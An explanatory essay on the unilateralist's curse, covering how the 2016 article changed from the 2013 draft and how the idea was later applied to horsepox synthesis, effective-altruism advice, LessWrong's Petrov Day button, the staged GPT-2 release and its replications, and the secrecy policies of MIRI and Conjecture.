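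The two versions of the paper differ slightly on how far holders should share what they know. In 2013 the authors called full sharing ideal where people can achieve it. In 2016 they removed that sentence and wrote that full sharing may be undesirable as well as impractical.

### What changed between the draft and the article

Bostrom and colleagues submitted their paper to the journal *Social Epistemology* in November 2014, and it appeared online in January 2016. The principle, the three routes to it and the three norms are the same as in the 2013 working paper. The main changes are in the closing discussion, which considers two objections to the principle in the working paper but only one in the article.

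The first objection in the working paper is that the principle would have held back progress. The principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped investigating and promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. Bostrom and colleagues called this implication "embarrassing" and said that it would extend to religious movements that were unpopular in their own time. They qualified this in a note, saying that Galileo may not have been in a unilateralist situation, because it is unclear that many other people could have done the same work, and some of those involved may have cared about more than the common good.

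The second objection is that the principle could strengthen groups that are already powerful. The example is a cartel of mafia bosses that any one of them could destroy by leaving. Society may be better off if each boss leaves as soon as it seems best to him, whatever the others think. A boss who followed the principle would hesitate to break up the cartel alone. The principle is meant only for people acting for the common good, but the authors point out that the bosses might believe they are.

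The working paper discusses Daniel Ellsberg under this second objection. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Everyone who could have leaked them had a high-level security clearance, and most of these people presumably thought a leak would do no good. The people likely to value a leak most, such as the American public and opponents of the war abroad, had no access to the documents.

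The 2016 article drops Galileo, the mafia cartel and the general warning about powerful groups. It keeps Ellsberg but now uses him as an example under the historical objection. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* pointed out in 2020 that Galileo had disappeared and Ellsberg had stayed, and that the article had lost most of its discussion of what unilateralism has done for science. This last claim is somewhat overstated, because the article still credits mavericks, dissidents and visionaries with much of what people now see as progress. The article also adds a passage on vetoes in the United Nations Security Council, so it says more than the working paper about the harm of blocking.

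The article should answer the objection about power but does not. The holders of a secret may also be the people it would embarrass. If officials have concealed a failing war, a vote among them will probably favour continuing to conceal it, and each may sincerely believe this serves the country. A norm of deferring to fellow holders then protects the group from the member most likely to expose it.

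### Whether history supports the principle

Sandberg had some misgivings from the beginning. He ended the 2012 message by saying that the paper had led to a conclusion "I intuitively do not like", which was to defer to consensus instead of acting alone.

Bostrom and colleagues "backtest" the principle in the article by asking whether the world would have done better if everyone had followed it, and they concede that the answer is far from clear. For example, if Ellsberg had decided by imagining a vote among everyone able to leak the Pentagon Papers, the documents would have stayed secret.

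One of their replies is that people may remember unilateral action mainly when it succeeded, perhaps because the successes were rarer than the failures but more extreme. This is a fair warning against judging from famous examples. But if a few successes were large enough to outweigh many small failures, unilateral action would have been good overall even though it usually went wrong. Deciding this would require estimating the total gains and losses, which the authors do not attempt.

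They also suggest that the problem in Ellsberg's case may lie in the choice of voters. Many people outside the government might have supported the leak if the imagined vote had included them. Including them probably gives the right answer for Ellsberg, but it makes the principle much less definite, because someone holding information can choose voters who would support what they already want to do, such as a sympathetic public for publishing or colleagues for staying silent.

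Ellsberg could also have followed the principle by adjusting his own estimate of the value of leaking. Under this approach, other people's silence is a warning only to the extent that it reflects their judgment of the common good. Officials who leaked secrets risked prison, so their silence was weak evidence that leaking would harm the public. Ellsberg might have reasoned this way and leaked the papers without violating the principle. The conflict with history therefore comes mainly from the voting norms, which count an official's opposition regardless of the reason for it.

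The authors' most important reply is that the curse can be real even if unilateral action has done more good than harm. Scholars in past centuries may have been far too deferential to authority for other reasons. If so, the curse pushed them towards independence and brought the amount of independent action closer to the right level. Removing it would have made things worse, just as extra caution does harm in a group whose members are already too pessimistic.

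In this reply, Bostrom and colleagues defend the theory by limiting its use. They accept that the principle would do harm wherever a stronger bias against acting alone already exists, and claim only an initial presumption in its favour. They think the presumption may be strong in modern science, which rewards originality and being first and may retain little of the old deference. They do not measure either bias, and whether a particular laboratory or research community is too bold or too timid remains an open factual question.

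The working paper contains one more reply, omitted from the article, that humanity may simply have been lucky. A gambler can win an irrational bet, though nobody should expect to keep winning through thousands of separate bets. The authors suggest that the many decisions to pursue new knowledge were closely connected, and so amounted to one large bet on science and innovation. That bet may have been unreasonable on the evidence of the time and still paid off. But this reply could explain away almost any historical record, so anyone who accepts it can hardly count history as evidence against the principle.

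In the working paper the authors also explain why it matters which of these replies is right. If past unilateralists were lucky, people should adopt the principle now. If the curse was offsetting too much deference, people should adopt the principle only where that deference has faded, or try to reduce both biases together. Correcting just one, they write, could be like putting a nice new boot on the left foot while keeping an old moccasin on the right.

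### Armstrong's limits on the argument

In April 2016 Armstrong limited the argument in another way, to areas where society has no other means of catching one person's mistake.

Armstrong thought such a means exists in the article's geoengineering example. Spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere is so cheap that most cities could probably pay for it, so on the simple model somebody is almost certain to start. Armstrong found it very unlikely that a city would do so over the rest of the world's objections, because countries usually handle such matters through long and tedious negotiations. The negotiators share information and estimates along the way, so a process that countries developed to solve coordination problems also reduces the curse.

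Armstrong connects this with Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman who saw a collective wisdom in inherited institutions. Even without sharing Burke's view, one can accept that institutions adapt to past failures. Courts, markets and academic debate can even make good use of individual bias by setting people with opposing biases against each other. In such settings, people may do better to argue their own cases with conviction than to all shade their estimates.

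Armstrong describes international negotiations as ending when every powerful party has at least grudgingly accepted the result and the others have overruled a few weaker objectors. Powerful parties therefore have something close to a veto, while weaker ones have very little power, which again raises the concern in the working paper about who benefits from coordination.

These protections don't cover rare disasters, because institutions learn from experience and have little experience of them. Estimates then depend on theoretical models, and people with different models reach very different answers. Larger errors in these estimates make the curse much worse. With five holders and V = −2, the formula for the curse gives an 11% chance that somebody makes the harmful release if the typical error is 1, and a 57.8% chance if it is 2.

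Armstrong uses leaded petrol as his example of weak regulation. Governments in the 1920s were poorly equipped to detect or control pollution, so nobody was ready to correct the designer's mistake, and the designer should have taken much more care. Regulation is stronger today, but Armstrong thinks that companies become responsible again when they know that a regulator is corrupt, badly managed or under the industry's influence.

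New technologies often arrive before regulation. A large technology company could release a popular product that harms many people, for instance by automating an entire profession, and governments might then be unable to reverse this. Armstrong advises such a company to take the unilateralist's curse into account, though it may still have good reason to go ahead. Small companies have less need to worry, since governments can more easily remove their products through regulation. Small holders of dangerous information have no such reason to worry less, because a government cannot withdraw a published method as it can a product.

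## The argument becomes advice in biosecurity and effective altruism, from 2016

On 19 January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper by virologists at the University of Alberta who had recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox that nobody had seen in nature for decades. Horsepox does not harm people, but smallpox killed hundreds of millions before a vaccination campaign wiped it out by 1980, and critics feared that the paper would help somebody bring it back. A month later Gregory Lewis, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked in *Horsepox synthesis* (2018) whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. (A different Lewis led the experiments on the curse.)

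Lewis imagined one scientist in a hundred pursuing research that no one should pursue. Even if each of a hundred scientists independently has only a 1% chance of misjudging a harmful experiment and going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

### Who decided about horsepox

David Evans's team in Alberta did the work in 2016 with money from Tonix, a New York pharmaceutical company that hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), the World Health Organization learned of the experiment in November 2016, and two journals rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* accepted it. Opponents had written to journals asking them not to publish it, according to the MIT Media Lab's excerpt from *A controversial virus study reveals a critical flaw*.

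Tonix could decide only what to pay for, Evans what to work on, and each journal what to print itself. The day after publication, the biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz objected in *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018). (Dual-use research can help people protect the public or harm it.) Koblentz thought the experiment had crossed a red line. In March, he added in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* that the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine was weak and the business case even weaker.

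Other experts, including DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, were less worried. In *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, they concluded that such experiments would remain technically difficult even after publication, which limits misuse by some kinds of attackers. If they were right, publication did less harm than the critics feared, so there is less harm for the curse to explain.

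Even if Koblentz was right about the harm, the model only loosely fits the decision to do the experiment. It assumes that everyone who could act wants the same outcome, but Tonix also hoped to make money. It also treats other people's inaction as a warning, but other laboratories may have left horsepox alone because nobody offered to pay them, rather than because they thought it dangerous. According to a radio report on KPBS (2018), Seth Lederman, the executive who wanted the virus, would not have wanted anyone to synthesise it had he known that a natural sample existed. If so, requiring him to consult others could have prevented the experiment without a vote or a veto, provided he asked somebody who knew about the sample.

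The decision to publish fits the model more closely, because any journal could publish the paper after others had declined it. Suppose publication had a value of V = −1 and the journals judged it independently, with the same errors as the holders in the model. A single journal would accept the paper 15.9% of the time, and at least one of three would accept it 40.4% of the time. An editor who knew about the earlier refusals therefore had a reason to be more cautious, though perhaps not a strong one, since journals reject papers for many reasons unrelated to danger. By then, the journals could withhold the details but not the fact that the synthesis had worked, because Evans had made headlines in 2017, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2020).

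Objecting in public also carried a risk. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2018) argued that coverage of the dispute had spread the hazard. He wanted to try peer review at an early stage, when critics can still persuade a researcher privately. In the same journal on the same day, Noyce and Evans (2018) answered their critics in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* and declared their funding from Tonix. When Tonix announced in 2020 that it had made another relative of smallpox, Koblentz complained that hardly anybody seemed to care.

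### Biosecurity advice without the curse

Lewis then wrote a broader paper with four colleagues, *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018). The colleagues included Sandberg, who had co-written the paper on the curse, and Gronvall, who had taken the milder view of horsepox. The paper cites horsepox as a recent sign that existing arrangements sometimes fail. It never mentions the unilateralist's curse, and its advice would apply just as well to a secret with only one holder.

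They recommend, first, that researchers look for possible hazards before doing the work. Once results exist, potential attackers can learn from an argument over publication which methods experts fear most. Researchers should also ask how much the information would help people with good intentions and people with bad ones. If a weapon requires several pieces of knowledge, for instance, the piece that is hardest to discover is the most dangerous to reveal. Finally, people who hold hazardous information should disclose it in the way that most disadvantages likely attackers. They might check who gets access, or publish a result without drawing attention to its possible misuse.

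In one of the paper's cases, secrecy delayed the correction of a mistake. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no treatment existed. But withholding the sequence also kept it from most of the laboratories that could have developed a treatment. When other laboratories obtained samples, they found that the toxin was less novel than reported and that an existing antitoxin worked against it. The first team had acted responsibly on its own estimate of the danger, but the estimate was wrong.

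Wide consultation can also fail to produce agreement. In 2011 two teams submitted papers on making bird flu more contagious, and a US government advisory board recommended against publication. Researchers paused such work while governments, professional societies and the World Health Organization discussed it. Most of the work eventually resumed, with new checks before funding, but Lewis, Millett and colleagues report that the arguments over publication remained largely unresolved. A rule requiring agreement before disclosure would probably have kept the papers secret indefinitely, whatever their value.

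Lewis, Millett and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a catastrophe does more harm than overestimating it. But they call for early thought and good research governance, and don't propose giving anyone a vote or a veto. Their advice is much closer to consultation than to a requirement for unanimity.

### Advice to effective altruists

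Effective altruists shortened the argument considerably. The reference site Effective Altruism Concepts had an undated entry on the curse, which dates from 2016 or later because it cited a 2016 Wikipedia article as well as the 2013 working paper. The entry listed three remedies, ranging from consultation to deference, without ranking them. Editors of the EA Wiki copied the text on 14 July 2021 and left the advice unchanged in their edits up to November 2022. The entry did not mention that other pressures may already make people too reluctant to act alone, or the concern about Galileo raised in the working paper.

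Schubert and Garfinkel applied the curse to effective altruism's own strategy in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (March 2017). They asked whether the movement should ally itself with a political party, grow large or relax its norms of honesty, all of which would be hard to undo. They list five considerations that they call fundamental and then eight secondary ones, the last of which is the curse. They also note that many irreversible decisions cannot be made by one person or organisation alone. A single group probably could not make the movement large if the rest resisted, but a small group could ruin its reputation for honesty.

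Schubert and Garfinkel were careful about where the curse applies but less careful about the remedy. They describe the principle of conformity as an agreed code of conduct that makes members unlikely to act against the group's wishes. That is a duty to defer, whereas the 2016 article also allows a holder to raise the threshold for acting and then act alone.

They also warn that if a movement can take an irreversible step at any time, and the chance of its doing so never falls below some minimum above zero, it will almost certainly take the step eventually. With a 2% chance each year, the probability over fifty years is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. The formula is the same as for the curse, with years in place of people. No rule about consulting others would remove this danger, because even a group that votes every year could take the step after a single mistaken vote.

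People got into the habit of making the argument about irreversibility on its own. In *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* (January 2023), MichaelA reported fairly often hearing, and making, the argument that people should put off an irreversible act because they can always do it later, but thought it was too simple.

Robert Wiblin and Howie Lempel published their article on accidental harm for 80,000 Hours on 16 October 2018. The current version mentions fraud charges from December 2022, so some of its advice may not have been in the original. The article tells readers to hold back when most of their field would disagree. It also gives a stricter rule, which is to run a project past informed people, try to agree on its value, and drop it if "a significant minority" still expects it to do significant harm. This threshold falls between majority rule and unanimity.

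80,000 Hours adds that people who merely find a project unimpressive don't count as objectors. The table shows how much this matters in the model with five holders. It counts two of the five as a significant minority and treats an estimate below −0.5 as an expectation of significant harm.

| Rule for five holders | Harmful release happens (V = −1) | Beneficial release never happens (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
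| A majority must approve | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Two who expect significant harm can block | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| Two who expect any harm can block | 0.3% | 18.1% |
| Everyone must approve | 0.01% | 57.8% |

A significant minority can safely have the power to block a release, as long as its members use it only for serious objections. The rule then does almost as well as a majority vote. If they block over any doubt, the group loses nearly a fifth of its beneficial releases.

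80,000 Hours keeps more of the 2016 paper's caveats about its own remedy than the reference entries do. It warns that people who defer too much never do anything new, and it expects the readers who least need the advice to take it most to heart. It also limits its strongest warnings to "fragile" fields, such as those that lack an expert consensus or where sensitive information can cause harm. It considers global health relatively safe.

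The EA Wiki's reading list on the curse includes Lewis's horsepox article, recommended there for connecting the curse to other factors, and Linchuan Zhang's *Framing issues with the unilateralist's curse*, a collection of short posts from January 2020. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects meant to improve the long-run future, has an undated digest of writing on information hazards. It includes the mildest advice of all, which is to estimate the value of an action, adjust for the curse where necessary, and act if the result is still positive. This "think twice" version of the norm is closest to the calculation in the 2016 paper.

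Two contributors to the digest disagreed about whether the curse supports secrecy. Corey Wood suggested that it supports openness, because a dangerous idea will get out anyway. Florian Dorner replied that openness could make people more likely to reveal hazards. If many people already know a secret, keeping quiet may only delay its release, but if few do, telling more people increases the number who could misjudge it.

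A later explainer on the movement's forum, probably from 2022, gives the bluntest advice. One of its suggestions is that readers can simply defer to what the group is doing, so if nobody has published the genome of an imaginary supervirus, they shouldn't either. Taken literally, this is stricter than requiring unanimity, because ten people with the genome who all favour publication could agree to publish under a unanimity rule, but if each copies the other nine, none of them will publish, even though nobody objects.

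The explainer as a whole is much more balanced than this one instruction. It urges readers to find out why others have not acted, recommends majority votes, and warns that a single objector can spoil a good plan. It also mentions Galileo and Ellsberg, and says that social pressure already discourages unilateral action in many settings. The explainer thus keeps most of the paper's qualifications, but a hurried reader could follow the instruction without them.

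Over these years the advice also spread from dangerous secrets to many kinds of projects. The explainer applies it to grants and to public warnings about AI, and *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* applies it to starting an AI rights movement too early. A badly timed campaign can do lasting damage, but critics can answer it, and a funder can stop paying for a project. Nobody can withdraw or counter a published weapon design in the same way, so a rule strict enough to prevent its publication may be much too strict for a campaign.

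### A button on LessWrong

LessWrong tried to make restraint a habit. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a warning of incoming American missiles and reported it as a malfunction, although he could not be certain it was one. Some rationalists commemorate him every year. In 2019 the site displayed a large red button, and Ben Pace, who organised the event, sent launch codes to 125 users he thought he could trust. Any one of them could take down the front page for 24 hours. Pace described this as practice in not acting unilaterally.

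The page stayed up. According to *Follow-Up to Petrov Day, 2019* (2019), 102 logged-in users pressed the button, some perhaps by accident, and 18 entered codes, but none of the 18 had received a real one. Pace hoped to build a tradition in which hundreds of users held back every year, but one success was only weak evidence that they would. If each of the 125 users sent codes had a 1% chance of launching, the page would still have stayed up 28% of the time. At least one of them also found the code in a spam folder only after the deadline.

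One critic objected that the exercise did not model the curse, since pressing the button did only harm. The curse arises only when well-meaning people might reasonably think an act beneficial. Jeff Kaufman, who had a code, came close to creating such a case when he considered using it in return for a donation to a malaria charity that the donor would not otherwise have made. Participants discussed a figure of $1,672. Two other people with codes objected, and although nobody knew what the remaining holders thought, Kaufman withdrew the offer unless somebody could arrange a broader poll.

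Another participant complained that if people avoid every unilateral act whose benefits are disputed, the group will do too little. On this view, people should practise acting alone only when the act still looks good after allowing for the curse. The 2016 paper recommends the same to people who adjust their own estimates, but a day spent not pressing a button gave them little practice in it. Others pointed out that Petrov was an odd model for the exercise, because he had followed his own judgment against his orders.

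Pace accepted much of this. He wrote that the key problem with attempts to lift the curse might be that it is "very easy to enforce dangerous conformity", and that he had deliberately kept the word "conformity" out of his announcement. It seemed to him that most people lean towards conformity, while a few unilateralists have done outsized harm. He was unsure how the harm from each compared, because failures caused by conformity often go unnoticed.

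## AI researchers decide what to withhold, 2017 to 2022

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that later made ChatGPT, announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release the full version. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages, and it could continue almost any opening with several coherent paragraphs. When the researchers gave it two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, its continuation named a fictional discoverer, Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz.

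OpenAI released a technical paper and a small version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), alongside *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and the training data and code. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading news, spam and fake social media posts. Several outsiders, including two law professors, had commented on drafts of the announcement, but OpenAI made the decision itself. The announcement does not mention the unilateralist's curse.

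OpenAI's staff also expected far more capable models than GPT-2 within a few years and wanted researchers to get used to caution before it mattered, even if it looked like a joke at the time. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers and others in the field, quotes a senior member of OpenAI who called the decision partly symbolic. Staff were also in a hurry because they assumed that Google would publish similar work in the usual way. In January 2019, Google researchers had listed writing realistic, long articles among the exciting uses of a related model.

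According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), some researchers saw the decision as a smart precaution and others saw it as a publicity stunt. OpenAI acknowledged from the start that other groups could reproduce the model. It hoped to keep the number of such groups small at first and to give people time to discuss the risks. In May it began what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and sharing the largest privately with selected partners.

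Shevlane argues that this could work only if every group able to build a similar model also held back, and that AI research is badly organised for such an agreement. The papers at one leading conference in 2020 came from nearly 500 organisations. More than half of the papers had only academic authors, and universities have little power to stop their researchers from publishing. Each advance is also small, so most of what a group needs to copy a model is already public. Shevlane cites the 2016 paper on the curse in a footnote about labs that might race one another and neglect safety. A race is a different problem from the curse because it requires rivals who gain by being first.

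### A student with a copy

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he promised to publish the model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He had spent about 200 hours on the project and had never used this kind of model before. Google had lent him the computing power, which he valued at about $43,000.

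In a separate essay of about 11,000 words, Leahy defended the plan and asked readers to argue against it. He argued, among other things, that the technology might push people to deal better with misinformation online. He told Shevlane that he distrusted authority and had thought OpenAI was a big organisation hoarding information out of greed. OpenAI's secrecy had also made the project more exciting.

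Leahy was publicly carrying out a duty to consult, but he set the terms so that silence counted as consent. He had already put his code online without waiting for advice, along with a smaller model that was still slightly larger than the biggest one OpenAI had then released.

Within a day of contacting OpenAI, Leahy was on a call with Jack Clark, the head of its policy team, and two of the researchers who had built GPT-2. Clark described possible misuse in more detail than OpenAI had published, citing Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy was more worried about the harm afterwards but still inclined to release.

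Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that studies how to build superintelligent AI safely and whose work he admired. Shlegeris didn't think releasing the model would do much direct harm, but he argued that researchers would one day build something truly dangerous, and that by then they needed to be in the habit of giving each other time. Leahy changed his mind at once. He did not want to become famous as the first person to break the norm, and less than a week after the announcement he wrote that he would not release the model.

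An observer on LessWrong praised Leahy's conduct as the way to avoid the unilateralist's curse. Leahy did follow the milder advice, since he explained why he disagreed with the others and listened to their answers. But he was persuaded by the case for protecting a norm, which would have been just as strong if his estimate of GPT-2 had been exactly right. He did not conclude, as the argument from the curse would suggest, that his estimate was probably too optimistic because others were holding back. He still stood by most of what he had written about the model, and Shlegeris largely agreed with him about it.

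Some readers thought Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately before issuing an ultimatum. That would have been more polite, but he would probably have released the model. His conversation with OpenAI failed to persuade him not to, and Shlegeris later confirmed that he and Leahy would not have talked if Leahy had not gone public. Leahy could publish 11,000 words asking for objections because he could describe his plan without giving the model away. The scientists in the airborne HIV example could not have consulted so widely without risking disclosure of what they had found.

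Leahy also gave up less by withholding the model than it first appeared. He reported in an *Addendum* on its quality that it was much weaker than OpenAI's. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower scores are better. On three standard tests, his model's perplexity was 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29, against 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51 for the original. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the small version OpenAI had published in February. A sceptic on LessWrong suggested that refusing on principle was a flattering way out of an embarrassment. Leahy answered that somebody could still have used the model as a shortcut to a better one, that he believed he knew how to fix it, and that his argument did not depend on its quality. He had, however, promised to release it when he thought it was as good as OpenAI's, and the call with Clark had not changed that.

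### The copies that came out

Other groups faced the same choice that year, and consulted different people.

| Who | Whom they consulted | What they did with their largest model |
|---|---|---|
| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI, May | Other language researchers, but not OpenAI | Gave it to researchers who emailed, then released it in September |
| Leahy, June | OpenAI, Shlegeris and anyone who wrote in | Withheld it |
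| Two graduate students at Brown University, August | Nobody at OpenAI about the release | Released it |
| Salesforce, September | The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, but not OpenAI's policy team | Released it |

The Washington team had built Grover, a model specialised in fake news, partly to learn how to detect it. Its lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that the biggest danger was withholding such models, because researchers could not then prepare defences. He was not worried about releasing Grover, but he held back the largest version at first because some colleagues were. Bostrom and colleagues would call this moral deference, because Zellers went along with a caution he thought mistaken. But his team published the training code, and he checked people who asked for the model by searching for their names on Google.

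In August OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and reported that coordination was ["difficult, but possible"](S11). 

By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had published a full-size model. Days later the Brown students published one, which they estimated cost about $50,000 in computing. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, argued that if two master's students with no experience of language modelling could copy GPT-2, a great many other people could too. It added that such models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text.

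In their first argument, the students confused being able to release a model with being willing to. Several groups already had the model and had withheld it for months, which was some evidence that others might also withhold it. The students' argument about secret copying was stronger, since a malicious group that built its own GPT-2 would not have announced it.

With six independent holders and a release as harmful as V = −1, the model of the curse gives a 64.5% chance that at least one of them releases. The GPT-2 case only partly fits that model, because some of those involved had commercial reasons to act. Leahy, the Brown students, the Washington team and Salesforce all used Google's cloud computers. One of the Brown students told Shevlane that Google wanted papers that showed off its chips, and that it had asked the pair to release their model quietly. The chipmaker Nvidia trained a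 much larger model and published the code but withheld the model itself. A senior member of OpenAI attributed that decision to fear of bad publicity.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. Another partner showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. But OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, and said the release completed its original plan. The senior member whom Shevlane interviewed admitted that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

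Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success that delayed public access to a comparable model by roughly four to seven months. Leahy's restraint can account for very little of that delay. Even if his copy had worked, withholding it would have gained only the 52 days between his deadline and the Brown students' release of theirs. Holders who withhold a model gain only the time until another holder publishes. OpenAI's partners put the delay to use by studying persuasion, propaganda and detection, although the harm they were preparing for did not appear that year.

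Clark later doubted the whole approach. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) wrote that the misuses OpenAI had predicted did happen, but mostly with much better models released far later. He suspected that an ordinary release would have led to fewer copies, because fewer people would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. Leahy's account of his motives supports this. If Clark is right, withholding the model increased the number of people who had one, which worsened the problem the curse describes. Clark also estimated that the cost of training a GPT-2 had fallen from about $50,000 to $250 in five years, which no agreement among the laboratories of 2019 could have prevented.

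### MIRI stops publishing by default

MIRI, Shlegeris's employer, had already gone much further than OpenAI. In November 2018 Nate Soares, then its executive director, announced that most of its new research would be "nondisclosed by default". Scientists normally publish unless there is a reason not to, but MIRI would now keep results inside the institute unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit for safety.

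Soares argued that work meant to clarify how advanced AI could be made safe might also help other people build it sooner. He added that researchers might think more freely if they did not have to worry about whether each new idea was safe to share, and that they could spend less time explaining their work to outsiders. These reasons do not depend on the curse, because they would apply even if nobody else had the same ideas. The policy also did not require agreement with anybody outside MIRI.

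At the end of 2020 MIRI reported that the research programme behind its secrecy policy had largely failed, and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Research of this kind often fails when done openly too, so the failure is not evidence that secrecy was a mistake. But outsiders had seen too little of the work to correct it along the way.

### A forecast as a hazard

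In October 2021, Jessica Taylor, a researcher who had left MIRI in 2017, published a long account of the institute and its surroundings. Taylor recalled being discouraged from a planned blog post that would have estimated when advanced AI would arrive. The reason given was that a real conversation on the subject among rationalists would make AI come sooner, which would be more dangerous. This was a concern about an information hazard rather than the unilateralist's curse, since nobody in Taylor's account argued that other people had made the same forecast and wisely kept it quiet. Taylor later published similar forecasting work and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was.

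One reader on LessWrong asked whether anybody would defend the reason Taylor had heard, since public discussion seemed very unlikely to change when AI would arrive and would help safety researchers plan. Someone close to the same circles partly defended it. This person thought that talk of AI arriving soon had somewhat encouraged research on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as they grow, and that this research had encouraged OpenAI to build larger models. But the person still thought the benefits of public discussion were probably greater.

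Another defender offered a harmless example. In about 2014 this person thought of treating music as a kind of image, so that programs for altering pictures could alter songs, but did not post the idea. The first similar paper they knew of appeared in 2018. Posting the idea might have brought that paper forward, or nobody might have acted on it. Such secrecy is usually hard to judge because no one can observe what would have happened if the idea had been posted.

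The most useful reply distinguished a forecast from the reasons for it. A forecast that AI will arrive soon gives a developer almost nothing to work with unless it also names the neglected method behind it, which tells the developer what to try. On this view, Taylor could have published a date and left out any sensitive reasoning. But readers cannot check a forecast without its reasons, so the people who most need to test it would have to take it on trust.

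### Whose rules?

In September 2020 Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, asked the field to agree on guidelines for which results to publish, whom to consult, and what to do with a result too dangerous to share. Organisations might already have private policies, but as far as Kosoy knew they did not discuss them with one another, so policies that were each sensible could still work badly together.

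David Manheim, who also works on catastrophic risks, replied that the people affected had to help write any guidelines, because rules imposed from outside make researchers defensive. Kosoy answered that the rules were for alignment researchers, so nobody would be imposing them from outside. Manheim still objected, writing that individuals and organisations would have to make their own decisions, "especially in light of the unilateralists' curse", but that a much broader discussion should accompany those decisions. He thought it unwise for members of the AI safety community to decide among themselves what to withhold from everyone else, when the work belonged largely to the wider field.

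Kosoy replied that the wider AI community had a different view of the risks and that most of its work was actively harmful. Kosoy wanted to withhold results from these same people, and so considered their opinion on the rules mostly irrelevant. Persuading them to adopt their own rules was, in Kosoy's view, a separate job for someone else.

The 2016 paper had left open who should get a vote, and the answer depends on the purpose of the rule. As Kosoy said, a group that wants to keep its own discoveries secret needs the consent only of those who know them. Asking anyone else would reveal the discoveries. But if the aim is to slow the spread of a technique that others can find for themselves, an agreement among alignment researchers does not bind the people most likely to publish it, a problem OpenAI had already faced with GPT-2.

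Another participant proposed that researchers talk to a few senior colleagues before publishing, so that the decision would rest with the organisation with the laxest standards rather than the individual with the laxest standards. This describes the unilateralist's curse without naming it, and the model gives a rough estimate of the gain. Suppose twenty researchers in four organisations of five all know something harmful, with V = −1 and independent errors. If anyone may publish, somebody does 96.8% of the time. If each organisation leaves the decision to one person, the figure falls to 49.9%, and if each takes a majority vote, it falls to 11.8%. Organisations can therefore get most of the benefit without agreeing with one another, provided their members abide by their own organisation's decision.

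The same participant pointed out that researchers can also publish a result without publicising it, since few people read most AI papers, or publish under a pseudonym. Someone else warned that software might soon identify authors by their style. There was also a proposal for a list of trusted people willing to give advice in confidence, which the proposer expected to be uncontroversial.

### Conjecture's levels of secrecy

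Almost two years later, Conjecture, a London AI safety firm headed by Connor Leahy, observed that people had written a great deal about information hazards but had rarely turned it into rules that anyone could follow. Since 2019, Leahy had also helped found EleutherAI, a collective that built language models and released them openly. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covered information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas. This included faster ways of training models, and even the fact that the company was interested in a method somebody else had already published. Outside reviewers, including the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, commented on the policy before its release.

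| Level | Who may know | Who must agree to make it more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list | Every member of the project, and the company's infohazard coordinator |
| Private | Named groups, such as the whole company or another organisation | Every member of the project, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Already open, and Conjecture assumed it could never take the information back |

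Leahy was the coordinator and knew every secret. Anyone could ask him to make a new project secret, and he had to justify a refusal. Before telling one more person a secret, a member consulted the project leader and gave the other members a chance to object. Leahy decided if somebody objected. He could also refuse when nobody had objected, but was supposed to do so only when he knew something the others did not. Anyone who deliberately leaked a secret, including an executive, would lose their job.

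Conjecture justified all this with a calculation. If each of thirty people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all thirty do so is 0.95^30, or 21%. At 99% each it is 74%, and at 90% it is 4%. The arithmetic is the same as for the unilateralist's curse, but Conjecture was mainly concerned with accidental leaks and did not mention well-meaning colleagues who might judge a release too favourably. Its calculation supports telling fewer people, but is no guide to how those people should decide whether to publish.

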